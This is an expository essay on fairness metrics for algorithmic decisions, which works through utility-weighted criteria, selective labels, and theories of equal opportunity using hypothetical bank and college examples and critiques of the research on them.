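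If the weights have no limit, any difference in probability between two groups, however small, can produce a gap of any size in their expected utilities. For example, 72.0 per cent of one group and 71.9 per cent of the other might get a loan and repay it. If a repaid loan is worth one million units and the other three weights are zero, the gap is 0.001 × 1,000,000, or 1,000 units. Fadina and Schmidt conclude that a decision process can be nearly equal in its probabilities and still "maximally unfair" in its utilities.

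That description is too strong. In this example the groups' averages are 720,000 and 719,000, and counting in cents instead of dollars would enlarge any gap in the same way. Relative to the stakes of each decision, the gap is exactly as small as the difference in probabilities. The proof does show that no tolerance is safe for every possible set of consequences, so a tolerance that suits small consumer loans may be far too generous for decisions about surgery or prison.

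The greater danger is that an auditor checks one probability and overlooks a large difference in another, as in Fadina and Schmidt's example of college admission. A college admits 80 per cent of both groups. Of the students it admits, 90 per cent of the standard group complete their degree but only 70 per cent of the protected group do. Completing is worth 170,000 in money and everything else is worth nothing. The college meets statistical parity, but the gap is

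170,000 × (0.80 × 0.90 − 0.80 × 0.70) = 27,200.

Admitting every applicant from the protected group would still leave a gap of 170,000 × (0.72 − 0.70) = 3,400. Even this figure assumes that the additional students would be as likely to finish as the others, which is optimistic if the college had been choosing the strongest applicants. If students who drop out also have debts of 60,000, the gap at equal admission rates rises to 36,800, and admitting everyone in the protected group reduces it only to 16,600.

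Fadina and Schmidt infer that the college has to improve completion rates, but that follows only if it keeps admitting 80 per cent of the standard group. They also consider a college with 1,000 places and 1,250 applicants, 250 of them from the protected group. If dropping out does no harm, this college can equalise expected utility by admitting about 97.3 per cent of the protected group, but it must then turn away about 43 people from the standard group whom it would otherwise have admitted.

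Fadina and Schmidt's mortgage example contains an error that reverses its conclusion. A buyer with savings of 90,000 wants a house that costs 300,000. They value a mortgage that the buyer repays at 310,000, a default at 160,000 and a refusal at 190,000, since a person who goes on renting keeps the savings. The bank accepts 80 per cent of both groups. Of those accepted, 95 per cent repay in the standard group and 90 per cent in the protected group, so 76 per cent of the standard group and 72 per cent of the protected group get a mortgage and repay it. The gap in expected utility between the groups is (310,000 − 160,000) × (0.76 − 0.72) = 6,000.

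Fadina and Schmidt then look for an acceptance rate p in the protected group that would close the gap, and find that the bank should cut it to 0.60. But they leave the share of the group that gets a mortgage and repays it at 0.72. That is impossible, because 72 per cent of a group cannot repay mortgages if only 60 per cent have one. If 90 per cent of the people accepted continue to repay, the share is 0.9p, and the groups are equal when

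150,000 × (0.76 − 0.9p) − 30,000 × (0.80 − p) = 0.

This simplifies to 90,000 − 105,000p = 0, so p is about 0.857. The bank has to accept more people from the protected group. Cutting the rate to 0.60 would widen the gap from 6,000 to 27,000.

With these weights, a person in the protected group who gets a mortgage can expect 0.9 × 310,000 + 0.1 × 160,000 = 295,000, which is 105,000 more than a refusal is worth. Refusing people would help them only if their chance of repaying were below 20 per cent. Even a bank that could identify every future defaulter in the protected group could lower its acceptance rate only to 0.72, and a gap of 3,600 would remain.

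### Do people choose differently when they think about utility?

Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026) tested whether people's preferred fairness metric changes when they have to consider utility and who deserves it. In March 2024, at a University of Zurich laboratory, 109 science and technology students read about an imaginary US employment agency that uses predictions to decide which job seekers receive coaching. Nobody in the story finds work without coaching, and coaching helps only some people. The system favours white job seekers, 69 per cent of whom get coaching and find a job, compared with 46 per cent of Black job seekers.

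The researchers divided the students into groups at random. An unguided group of 54 chose the one of four metrics they considered most appropriate. The metrics compared Black and white job seekers by prediction accuracy, by the share who get coaching (statistical parity), by the share who get coaching among those who would benefit from it (true-positive parity), or by the share of all job seekers who get coaching and then find a job.

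The other 55 students chose a metric indirectly, through their answers to two questions. They first picked one of three utility matrices containing only zeros and ones. In one matrix, everyone who is coached benefits. In another, only those who then find a job do, and in the third, everyone whose outcome the system predicts correctly does. Next, the students decided whether all job seekers deserve the same average utility, or whether the comparison should include only people whom coaching would help, since money spent on the others is arguably wasted. The counts below follow from the figures that Kandul and colleagues report.

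| Metric | Unguided (54) | Guided (55) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 19 | 6 |
| Statistical parity | 14 | 8 |
| True-positive parity | 17 | 31 |
| Coached and found a job, among all | 4 | 10 |

The guided students ended up with different metrics. Kandul and colleagues emphasise the last row because they think that metric best fits the benefits in the story. They report a z-score of 3.28 for the increase, which would make it very unlikely to be due to chance. But an increase from 4 of 54 to 10 of 55 gives a z-score of about 1.7, below the usual threshold of 1.96.

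The guided choice also favoured true-positive parity. Anyone who thought that only people whom coaching would help should count ended up with that metric, whichever matrix they had picked. Three of the six possible pairs of answers lead to it, and one leads to each of the other three metrics. If the guided students had answered at random, about 27 or 28 would have ended up with true-positive parity and about 9 with each of the others. Their actual choices do not differ significantly from this pattern (p = 0.64). The students may well have answered sincerely, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of thinking about utility from the effect of how the answers were matched to metrics.

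Twenty-five of the 55 students picked the matrix the researchers considered most plausible, in which only people who find a job benefit. Fifteen picked the one that rewards correct predictions, although it treats being correctly turned away as a benefit. A few of them said that a correct classification improves people's well-being, without saying why. The students were almost evenly split on desert, with 31 of 55 in favour of counting only the people whom coaching would help.

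Guidance did not affect how fair the students later found the agency's decisions. Students who ended up with accuracy as their metric, on which the groups differed by only five percentage points, rated the decisions 4.2 on average on a seven-point scale. Those whose metric showed the gap between 69 and 46 per cent rated them 2.5. A company that can choose the metric may therefore be able to influence how fair its system looks.

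The experiment is weak evidence about how people would set weights in real decisions, because the students were not job seekers and could not enter their own values. Other participants have also shown quite different preferences. In the 2025 study *I think this is fair*, 26 people who focused on outcomes could choose among eight metrics or define their own. None chose statistical parity, and only six used the same metric, or combination of metrics, for every feature they had selected.

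### Outcomes that nobody sees

Even with agreed weights, the auditor lacks outcomes for the people the bank refused, a gap researchers call the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research on lending in which tests on approved applicants alone systematically misrepresented how accurate and fair an algorithm was for all applicants.

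The simplest remedy is to give both kinds of refusal the same weight. Fadina and Schmidt call this the reduced setting. The auditor then needs to know only how many people the bank approved and how many of them repaid. If every refusal counts 0 in the running example, the averages are 6.80 and 4.20, and the gap is 2.60 instead of 2.64. The drawback is that refusing a creditworthy applicant no longer counts as a harm.

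Alternatively, the auditor can work out the smallest and largest the gap could be. The bank refused 200 people in group A and 400 in group B. In each group, anywhere from none to all of them might have repaid, so group A's expected utility must lie between 6.60 and 6.80, and group B's between 3.80 and 4.20. The gap is therefore between 2.40 and 3.00. If refusing a creditworthy applicant counts −5 instead of −1, the range widens to between 1.60 and 4.60, but group A is always ahead.

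The missing outcomes matter far more to an auditor who looks only at creditworthy applicants. The true-positive rate could be anywhere from 0.78 to 1 in group A and from 0.55 to 1 in group B, so the auditor cannot tell from the bank's records alone which group does better. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops this kind of reasoning for trade-offs between fairness and accuracy. An auditor has to consider every possible distribution of the missing outcomes and, under each one, compare the system being tested with the best systems achievable under that same distribution.

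A model can narrow the range by estimating how likely each refused applicant was to repay. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) describes how a decision maker can use such estimates to fill in the missing outcomes and then measure the gap for everyone. The estimates may be wrong, because the bank has repayment records only for people it approved, who may differ from those it refused in ways the data do not show. If the model underestimates how many people in group B would have repaid, it also underestimates the harm of refusing them. The bank could check the estimates by lending to a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally refuse, though some would end up in debt as a result.

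The method in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* is compatible with the view that a refused applicant's outcome exists but is hidden, and with the view that there is no outcome because there was no loan to repay. On the second view, no refused applicant is simply creditworthy, so it is unclear how to apply the weights of −1 and 0. An auditor could still weight each refusal by the estimated probability of repayment, so that a refused applicant with a probability of 0.3 would count as −0.3.

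### Whose values, and who sets them

The matrix gives everyone in the same position the same weight. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) point out in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart’s Law?* that a job interview is worth more to someone unemployed, and that an unnecessary treatment with severe side effects does more harm to people already in poor health. If such circumstances are more common in one group, the same decision has a different average value for that group.

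Baumann and colleagues allow for this by letting the weights depend on the group, or even on the individual. Suppose creditworthy applicants in group B find it hard to get a loan elsewhere, so that a refusal counts as −5 for them and −1 for creditworthy applicants in group A. Group B's average falls from 4.08 to 3.60, and the gap grows from 2.64 to 3.12. Differences within a group need not change the result. If a repaid loan is worth 6 to half of the 480 borrowers in group B who repay and 14 to the other half, the average is still 10. But that average holds only for the people the bank currently approves. If a new decision rule approves borrowers who need the money more, the auditor has to measure the average again.

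When both groups have the same weights, identical probabilities guarantee identical expected utilities. Separate weights remove this guarantee, so Fadina and Schmidt use common benchmark values. Common values are easier to defend against the charge that an auditor adjusted them to favour one group, but they hide real differences in what people stand to lose. Reporting the gap in expected utility under both common and separate weights would let readers judge how much the choice of weights affects it.

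Nobody has yet tested a reliable procedure for obtaining the weights. Hertweck and colleagues acknowledge that they offer only a sketch, and that comparing one person's well-being with another's is notoriously difficult. They rely on experts, whose judgement may differ from the preferences of the people affected. Weerts and colleagues add that putting a number on an outcome is inherently political. They think it helps to consider only the person the bank is deciding about, because then nobody has to value the outcome for society as a whole.

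A bank could still choose weights that suit it. The profit-seeking bank described earlier lends only to people with a repayment probability above 0.80. With the weights of Hertweck and colleagues, applicants benefit from a loan at any probability above 0.31, so the bank turns away many people whom a loan would help. But if the bank scores a default at −44, the applicants' threshold rises to 44/55, or 0.80, the same as the bank's. The bank could then present its most profitable rule as best for its customers. Borrowers and debt advisers could challenge the −44, provided the bank has to publish its matrix.

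## Equal outcomes or equal opportunity: whose utilities to compare

With the weights of Hertweck and colleagues, group A's expected utility is 2.64 units higher than group B's across all applicants, including those who would default. Among applicants who would repay, the gap is 1.1 units. Which figure measures unfairness depends on who has a claim to the benefit, and people who want equal outcomes disagree about that with people who want equal opportunity. The auditor has to choose the groups before taking a side.

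### Choosing the groups

Almost any system will pass if the auditor can choose the groups freely. Suppose the hypothetical bank has two branches, and each serves a random half of the applicants from both groups. Customers of each branch then average about (6.72 + 4.08)/2 = 5.40 units, so there is no gap between branches. A bank can also keep the groups as they are and change who gets the loans until the averages match, without treating any individual more fairly. Critics of group fairness call this "fairness gerrymandering".

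Hertweck and colleagues hope to prevent gerrymandering by requiring that group membership be a plausible cause of inequality. Being a customer of one branch rather than another does not meet this condition. The condition is weak because general knowledge of society is enough to apply it, whereas stricter causal methods require a model of how, say, ethnicity affects income and income affects repayment. They concede that group membership may therefore not fully explain a gap that the auditor finds, but conjecture that the condition makes gerrymandering harder in practice.

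Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, instead require the compared groups to be socially salient, meaning that perceived membership matters to how people interact in many areas of life. Membership does not have to cause the inequality. Suppose a grader misjudges younger students' papers more often than older students', and one religious group is younger than another. Loi and colleagues consider this unfair to the younger religious group, even though the grader ignores religion, as long as the link between age and religion is stable in that society. Someone who requires a causal link would first ask whether religion helps cause the age difference. Ethnicity and gender usually meet both conditions, so an auditor of the bank does not need to settle this dispute.

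Groups also overlap. The table shows invented expected utilities for a bank with 500 applicants in each cell.

| Invented figures | Men | Women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Group B | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Average | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If women in group A and men in group B get half as much as everyone else, an auditor who compares group A with group B, and then men with women, may still find no gap. The auditor can find it by comparing all four combinations. Dividing people further by age, disability and district is possible, but a group of only ten applicants may show a large gap by chance. Hertweck and colleagues add that inequalities between very many tiny groups are hard to judge morally, so stakeholders have to concentrate on the few combinations that matter most to them.

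### Everyone, or only people with the same claim

The claim differentiator, J, is the feature, such as need or merit, that determines who has which claim. An auditor who doesn't use one compares whole groups and requires equal outcomes. Using one means accepting inequalities between people who differ in J. In the lending example of Hertweck and colleagues, representatives of the applicants agree that only clients who will repay have a claim to benefit. J is then the outcome Y, and the auditor compares only people who will repay (Y = 1).

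In the hypothetical bank, the average for these people is (720 × 10 − 80 × 1)/800 = 8.9 in group A and (480 × 10 − 120 × 1)/600 = 7.8 in group B. The table also shows what would happen if the bank could predict repayment perfectly and so lent to exactly those who would repay.

| Invented figures | A now | B now | Gap now | A, perfect prediction | B, perfect prediction | Gap, perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
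| Would repay | 8.9 | 7.8 | 1.1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Would default | −2.0 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone | 6.72 | 4.08 | 2.64 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

Perfect prediction closes the gap among people who would repay, but average utility across the whole group is still 8.0 in group A and 6.0 in group B, because 800 people in group A and only 600 in group B get a loan worth 10 units. This is the base-rate problem, in which a bank can make the right decision about every applicant and still leave the groups with unequal average utility because they differ in the share of members who would repay.

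Most of the present gap has the same cause. If people in group B fared exactly as well as people in group A with the same Y, group B would average 0.6 × 8.9 + 0.4 × (−2.0) = 4.54, and the gap would still be 2.18. With these weights, no set of decisions can give group B an average above 6.0, since a loan to someone who will default lowers it. Group A already averages 6.72, so the bank could equalise the whole groups only by making group A worse off.

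### Formal, Rawlsian and luck-egalitarian opportunity

Comparing people with the same J is a form of equal opportunity, but philosophers use that phrase in several ways. Formal equality of opportunity means that anyone may apply and that decision makers consider only relevant qualifications. Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021), in *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, note that computer scientists usually translate this into removing protected attributes from the data, which often fails because other features reveal them. They think formal equality also requires that a test be equally accurate for all groups. The SAT, a US college entrance test, overestimates students who could afford a lot of preparation and underestimates those who could not. A college that relies on it therefore favours richer applicants, even if it never considers their wealth. Similarly, the hypothetical bank's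 applicants in group B can complain that its system overlooks 20 per cent of creditworthy people in their group but only 10 per cent in group A.

Formal equality ignores how people came by their qualifications. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a society in which any child may compete to become a warrior, but only warriors' children get enough food and training to win. Advantages and disadvantages also compound, even if each decision is formally fair. Arif Khan and colleagues describe a borrower with bad credit who gets a loan at an extortionate interest rate, defaults because of the rate, and is offered even worse terms next time.

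Rawls therefore also required that people with the same native talent and the same willingness to use it have the same prospects, whatever family they were born into. Luck egalitarians go further and want only choices and effort to count, because nobody chooses their talents either.

The economist John Roemer made the luck-egalitarian idea measurable. Circumstances affect how much effort people make, so Roemer compares people by how their effort ranks among others in the same circumstances. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with four job applicants. Alice and Bob each have five years of education, Anna has three and Ben has seven. On the paper's account of Rawls's view, Alice and Bob should have the same prospects. For Roemer, Alice should have the same prospects as Ben, since each ranks first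 within their gender, and Bob may get a less desirable job than Alice. The example is a little unfair to Rawls, who worried about unequal access to education and would not treat years of schooling simply as a sign of talent and motivation.

Applied to the bank, Roemer's method gives the same gap as comparing the whole groups. Suppose the bank predicts repayment perfectly, and an auditor ranks the applicants within each group from most to least likely to repay. The top 60 per cent of both groups get loans and the bottom 20 per cent of both do not. The 20 per cent in between get loans in group A, where they would repay, but not in group B, where they would default. If equal rank means equal effort, these applicants tried equally hard but get 10 units in group A and 0 in group B. Averaged over all ranks, the difference is 0.2 × 10 = 2.0, which is also the gap between the whole groups.

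Averaging utility over all the ranks in a group gives the group's average utility. Heidari and colleagues use this fact to build a measure that does not require anyone to estimate effort, though they aim to raise the lower group's average rather than to equalise the two. So someone who believes in equal opportunity in Roemer's sense may have good reason to compare whole groups, just like someone who believes in equal outcomes. Equal averages are only a minimum, however, because Roemer wants equality at every rank.

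Arif Khan and colleagues like Roemer's method for college admissions, but note that it gives no rule for choosing between the top candidates of different groups. They also doubt that anyone can separate effort from circumstance. For example, when a gifted child in a circus family practises hard, the family responds with more training, and the child then practises even harder. Employers and lenders, meanwhile, have to deal with people as they are. A bank needs customers who will repay, so it can't lend to people just because they would have repaid with better luck.

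### Matching fairness metrics to the ideals

Heidari and colleagues express these ideals as formulas. Let a be the utility a person actually gets and d the utility they should get in view of everything they are accountable for. The difference u = a − d is the person's undeserved advantage or disadvantage. Rawlsian equality of opportunity, as Heidari and colleagues define it, requires that among people with the same d, the distribution of u be the same whatever their irrelevant characteristics z:

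F(u | z, d) = F(u | z′, d).

The luck-egalitarian version replaces d with the person's rank in d among people with the same z. Several familiar metrics provably follow from particular choices of a and d. In the table, the prediction and the decision are the same thing.

| Metric | What it requires | What people should get (d) | What they get (a) | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Equal approval rates | The same for everyone | D | Rawlsian |
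| Equalised odds | Equal approval rates among people with the same Y | Y | D | Rawlsian |
| Equal accuracy | Equal error rates | The same for everyone | 1 for an error, otherwise 0 | Rawlsian |
| Predictive parity | Equal repayment rates among people with the same decision | D | Y | Luck-egalitarian |

Anyone who uses one of these metrics to secure equal opportunity should be ready to defend the moral assumption behind it. Equalised odds rests on the assumption that people with the same outcome are equally deserving. Predictive parity rests on the assumption that people are accountable for their predicted risk, which sounds odd but has a parallel in law. Courts punish drunk drivers who did not cause an accident, because whether a drunk driver hits someone is largely luck. Equalised odds and predictive parity generally conflict, much as the two tests in the COMPAS dispute did. Heidari and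 colleagues find this conflict less troubling than it looks, because the two metrics rest on different moral assumptions and usually at most one is acceptable in a given case.

Equal accuracy is a poor criterion because it treats an error that helps someone the same as an error that hurts them. The case for statistical parity is also weaker than Heidari and colleagues suggest. Their example is an invasive medical examination that is good for people with a disease and bad for everyone else. With those utilities, their formula requires equal accuracy. It would require statistical parity, which here means equal examination rates, only if the examination were worth the same to sick and healthy people.

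The label "Rawlsian" describes the form of the equation better than it describes Rawls's view. The definition assumes that circumstances do not affect d, but they do affect whether someone can repay a loan. Arif Khan and colleagues point out that Rawls was concerned with people's opportunities to develop their abilities from childhood onwards, which it is too late to provide by the time a bank considers an application.

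### Fair equality of chances

Loi and colleagues drop the assumption that accountability is the only thing that can justify inequality. Their principle, fair equality of chances, requires that

E(U | G = g, J = j) = E(U | G = g′, J = j)

for any two socially salient groups g and g′ and every value j of J, which may stand for need, contribution, responsibility or anything else that justifies unequal outcomes. The formula is essentially the egalitarian criterion of Baumann and colleagues. Loi and colleagues add an account of why a decision maker should satisfy it.

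Loi and colleagues start from procedures that aim at an independently defined just result but sometimes miss it, as a criminal trial does when it convicts an innocent person. Every such mistake is unjust, but under their principle the procedure is unfair only if the mistakes tend to fall more heavily on one socially salient group than on another. A lottery therefore satisfies the principle even though it gives many people what they do not deserve, and the procedure with the fewest mistakes may violate it. They present the principle as necessary but not sufficient for fairness.

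Loi and colleagues argue mainly from intuition. If courts convict 30 per cent of innocent Black men and 20 per cent of innocent white men, this seems unfair even to someone who learns that race itself is not the cause. The example is persuasive, but it will not convince those who think only the treatment of individuals matters. Loi and colleagues say they offer no deeper argument for caring about inequality between groups.

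Loi and colleagues apply the principle to a city that gives cash to children who would otherwise leave school early. The cash is the benefit and leaving school is what justifies receiving it, so J = Y and the principle requires equalised odds. Their example for predictive parity is a company that tells amateur drivers whether it is safe for them to race. The benefit is survival, and only drivers whom the company has advised to race have a full claim to it, so J = D. They admit that they chose the underlying theory of justice to fit the example.

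J = D would be hard to justify in lending. Unlike a driver who can heed a warning, a rejected applicant can do nothing with a refusal, and the bank would be using its own decision to justify the resulting inequality. The hypothetical bank would fail under J = D anyway, because the applicants it approves average 8.5 units in group A and 7.0 in group B. It also fails under J = Y, where the gap is 1.1 units among people who would repay and 0.5 units, in group B's favour, among people who would default.

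### Do would-be defaulters have a claim?

The case for comparing only people who would repay starts with the bank's need to get its money back. With the weights used here, a loan also harms anyone who cannot repay it, so someone who would default loses nothing of value when the bank turns them away.

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) add two objections to statistical parity. When base rates differ, statistical parity rules out even a perfect predictor, which they think can hardly be called discriminatory. It also lets a bank choose borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of both. Comparing expected utility partly avoids the second objection, because careless lending causes defaults, which lower the group's average. The first objection applies fully to any comparison of whole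 groups, as the figures of 8.0 and 6.0 show.

However, people with no claim to a loan can still have a claim not to be led into debt. Suppose the bank approves all 400 would-be defaulters in group B and changes nothing else. Group B's average falls from 4.08 to (4,680 − 2,000)/1,000 = 2.68. The average among people who would repay stays at 7.8, so an auditor who looks only at them would not notice the change. The example supports the doubts of Baumann and colleagues about ignoring defaulters. A supporter of equal opportunity can accept this point and also compare would-be defaulters across the two groups. After the change, they average −5 in group B and −2 in group A.

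### What the outcome records

The argument for comparing whole groups is that Y may not be a neutral fact about people. Weerts and colleagues distinguish two kinds of bias. Measurement bias means the records are inaccurate, for example because clerks are more lenient about late payments by men than by women. "Life's bias" means the records are accurate but reflect unequal circumstances. For example, women may really default more often because more of them are single parents with unpredictable expenses.

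Measurement bias can hide much of the unfairness among creditworthy people. Suppose the hypothetical bank's clerks count late payments as defaults in group B but overlook them in group A. Of the 400 people recorded as defaulters in group B, 200 would count as repaying by group A's standard, and the bank approves 40 of those 200. Group B then has 800 creditworthy applicants, of whom the bank approves 520 and refuses 280. They average (520 × 10 − 280 × 1)/800 = 6.15 units, so the gap from group A is 2.75 instead of 1.1. The base-rate problem also disappears, since a bank that predicted the true outcomes perfectly would give both groups 8.0.

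Labels can mislead even when they are unbiased. Hardt and colleagues tested their metric on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, and counted people as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account within the next 18 to 24 months. At the score lenders commonly used as a cut-off, 18 per cent of people defaulted by this definition, but the risk of default on a particular new loan was only about 2 per cent. Many people without a claim under the first definition would therefore have one under the second. They chose the broader definition because it showed the differences between metrics more clearly, and they warn that target variables can be unreliable or biased.

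In *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, Yeom and Tschantz (2018) say that a model amplifies disparity if the gap between groups in its decisions is larger than the gap in the trait that really matters. The hypothetical bank's approval rates differ by 0.20, and so do the recorded base rates, so the bank amplifies disparity if the groups are really equally creditworthy but not if the records are accurate. Yeom and Tschantz argue that people who want to avoid amplification have reason to require equalised odds if they believe the records, and statistical parity if they believe the groups are equally creditworthy. Equalised odds are more demanding than this aim requires, because the bank avoids amplification if the records are accurate, even though creditworthy people in group B are twice as likely to be refused.

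The real trait is usually impossible to measure, so an auditor often cannot find out which view is right. Even if the groups really are equal, a higher approval rate helps group B only if the bank can tell which of the people it now refuses would repay. Weerts and colleagues make the same point about a disease that is harder to detect in one group, where treating more people does little good if doctors cannot tell who is ill.

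Life's bias calls for a different response, because people whom poverty has made unable to repay really would default. The best argument for comparing whole groups is that this includes people who never had the chance to become creditworthy, whereas comparing only creditworthy people leaves them out. The gap of 2.0 under perfect prediction measures an inequality that would take better wages, childcare or cheaper credit to remove. It doesn't justify lending to people who would default, since that would harm them. But the bank can help by making credit cheaper. If some people default only because the interest rate is so high, then whether they "would repay" depends partly on the bank's own terms.

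### Are people responsible for whether they repay?

Luck egalitarians can accept Y as a claim differentiator only if people are responsible for it. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) notes that egalitarians disagree about which attributes and circumstances people can rightly be held responsible for. Repayment is a mixed case because some people choose not to pay when they could, while others can't pay because they lost their jobs when a factory closed.

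Suppose that 100 people in each group would default through recklessness, and the other would-be defaulters, 100 in group A and 300 in group B, through bad luck such as illness or redundancy. Each group then has 900 prudent members. If the bank predicts perfectly, prudent people average 800 × 10/900 = 8.9 units in group A and 600 × 10/900 = 6.7 in group B. Perfect prediction closes the gap among people who would repay but leaves a gap of 2.2 units among people who behave equally responsibly. A luck egalitarian should therefore use prudence, not repayment, as the claim differentiator. However, banks don't record prudence, and the reasons for a default are often impossible to separate.

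One can defend Y as the claim differentiator without appealing to responsibility. A loan is for people who can repay it, just as a job is for people who can do it, whether or not they are responsible for that ability. This argument is reasonable, but it supports formal equality of opportunity and does not answer the complaint that group B had fewer chances to become creditworthy.

### Does the metric deserve its name?

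Hardt and colleagues named true-positive parity "equality of opportunity" because they reasoned that people who pay back their loans should have an equal opportunity to get one. The metric protects such people. In the credit score data, a single cut-off for everyone made it much harder for Black people who would not default to qualify than for white or Asian people who would not default. Hardt and colleagues also expect the metric to give lenders a reason to improve their predictions for groups they predict badly, because under it the lender bears the cost of the uncertainty.

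Formal equality of opportunity is the closest of the ideals that share the metric's name, but it doesn't fully match the metric. Formal equality depends on the reasons for a decision, while the metric uses only decisions, outcomes and group membership. Hardt and colleagues construct two cases with identical statistics. In one, the best score uses something like the language people speak at home, which helps prediction only because it reveals their group. In the other, the best score uses only wealth, which directly affects repayment. Because the statistics are identical, either both scores satisfy the metric or both fail it, whereas formal equality would forbid the first and could allow the second. Equal true-positive rates may also require different cut-offs for different groups, which, as Weerts and colleagues observe, seems to violate formal equality unless the different cut-offs correct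 for a bias in the scores.

The metric is further from what Rawls and the luck egalitarians had in mind, and "equal approval rates for the creditworthy" would be a more accurate name for it. It would satisfy luck egalitarians only if repayment were a matter of choice, and it does not measure whether equally talented children had the same chance of becoming creditworthy adults. Hardt and colleagues do not claim that it does. They regard it as a way to find possible problems to investigate, and say that satisfying it does not prove that a system is fair.

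## The criterion as a formula, and what group averages hide

An auditor can compare whole groups or only people with the same claim, but the comparison has the same form in both cases. Baumann and colleagues write the egalitarian criterion as

E(U | J = j, A = 0) = E(U | J = j, A = 1).

U is utility, A is 0 for one group and 1 for the other, and J is a person's claim. The vertical bar means "among people with", so the left-hand side is the average utility of members of the first group whose claim is j. J drops out of the equation if everyone has the same claim. Otherwise, the equation has to hold for every value of J that matters morally, which may be only Y = 1.

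### The criterion and the utility gap

A system either satisfies this equation or does not. Hardly any real system will, because the averages of two large groups almost never agree to the last decimal, so an auditor also needs to know how far apart they are. Baumann and colleagues measure this by the absolute difference,

F = |E(U | J = j, A = 0) − E(U | J = j, A = 1)|,

which is the utility gap.

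In *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024) use "criterion" for a condition that a system meets or fails, and "metric" for a measure of how far the system is from meeting it. An auditor who sets a tolerance, such as F < 0.5, turns the metric back into a pass-or-fail test. A criterion can have several metrics. The ratio of the two averages also shows whether they are equal, but it may rank two systems that fail the criterion in a different order from F.

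The weights used so far are 10 for a repaid loan, −5 for a default, −1 for refusing a creditworthy applicant and 0 for any other refusal. With these weights, F is 2.64 for the hypothetical bank's whole groups, 1.1 among people who would repay and 0.5 among people who would default.

F does not show which group is better off, so an auditor should also report the averages. The gap of 1.1 favours group A, and the gap of 0.5 favours group B. Baumann and colleagues leave open how to combine gaps for different values of J into one number. Subtracting 0.5 from 1.1 would be a mistake, because a creditworthy applicant in group B gains nothing when the bank spares other members of the group a default.

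### Standard metrics as special cases

Suppose that utility depends on the decision alone, so that an approval is worth w₁ and a refusal w₀, whether or not the applicant would repay. A group's expected utility is then

E(U | A = a) = w₀ + (w₁ − w₀) · P(D = 1 | A = a),

where the last term is the group's approval rate. When we subtract one group's expected utility from the other's, w₀ cancels out:

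F = |w₁ − w₀| · |P(D = 1 | A = 0) − P(D = 1 | A = 1)|.

The utility gap is the gap in approval rates multiplied by a constant. It is zero exactly when the approval rates are equal, a condition called statistical parity. If every approval were worth 10 and every refusal 0, the bank's utility gap would be 10 × 0.20 = 2.0.

Among people who would repay, only the weights w₁₁ and w₀₁ come into play, so

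E(U | Y = 1, A = a) = w₀₁ + (w₁₁ − w₀₁) · P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = a).

The same subtraction shows that F is |w₁₁ − w₀₁| times the gap in true-positive rates. For the bank, this is |10 − (−1)| × |0.90 − 0.80| = 11 × 0.10 = 1.1, as before.

Baumann and colleagues do the same for the other standard metrics. In the table, "legitimate features" are characteristics that may justify different treatment, such as income.

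| Metric | Rate that must be equal | People with the same claim | Weights it presupposes | Bank's utility gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Approval | Everyone | w₁₁ = w₁₀ ≠ w₀₁ = w₀₀ | Weights do not fit |
| Conditional statistical parity | Approval | People alike in legitimate features | w₁₁ = w₁₀ ≠ w₀₁ = w₀₀ | Weights do not fit |
| True-positive parity | Approval | People who would repay | w₁₁ ≠ w₀₁ | 11 × 0.10 = 1.1 |
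| False-positive parity | Approval | People who would default | w₁₀ ≠ w₀₀ | 5 × 0.10 = 0.5 |
| Equalised odds | Approval | People with the same Y | Both of the above | 1.1 and 0.5 |
| Predictive parity | Repayment | People the bank approved | w₁₁ ≠ w₁₀ | 15 × 0.10 = 1.5 |
| False-omission parity | Repayment | People the bank refused | w₀₁ ≠ w₀₀ | 1 × 0.10 = 0.1 |
| Sufficiency | Repayment | People with the same D | w₁₁ ≠ w₁₀ and w₀₁ ≠ w₀₀ | 1.5 and 0.1 |

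In this example, the groups differ by 0.10 in each of four rates: the true-positive rate, the false-positive rate, the repayment rate among people approved, and the rate at which people refused would have repaid. The corresponding utility gaps range from 0.1 to 1.5, because whether a borrower repays affects utility much more than whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

Every row also requires the relevant weights to be the same in both groups. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that refusal costs a creditworthy applicant in group B 5 units instead of 1. If the bank raised group B's true-positive rate to 0.90, it would achieve true-positive parity, but creditworthy applicants in group B would average 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5 units, against 8.9 in group A. To close the gap, the bank would have to approve about 92.7 per cent of creditworthy applicants in group B.

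*Four Bottomless Errors and the Collapse of Statistical Fairness* (2025) accuses researchers in this field of reasoning in the wrong order: "Math creates ethics, instead of ethics determining the uses of math." It describes a lecturer who promises a precise account of unfairness and then presents a series of statistical distributions as that account. The complaint is fair when someone picks a metric from the table because the data happen to be available. It is weaker against someone who starts with weights and claims and then works out which rates to compare, but even that person has usually decided to compare averages without asking whether averages are what matters.

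### More than two groups

With several groups, an auditor can subtract the lowest average from the highest, which is the example Hertweck, Heitz and Loi give. The auditor can also add up the gaps between all pairs of groups.

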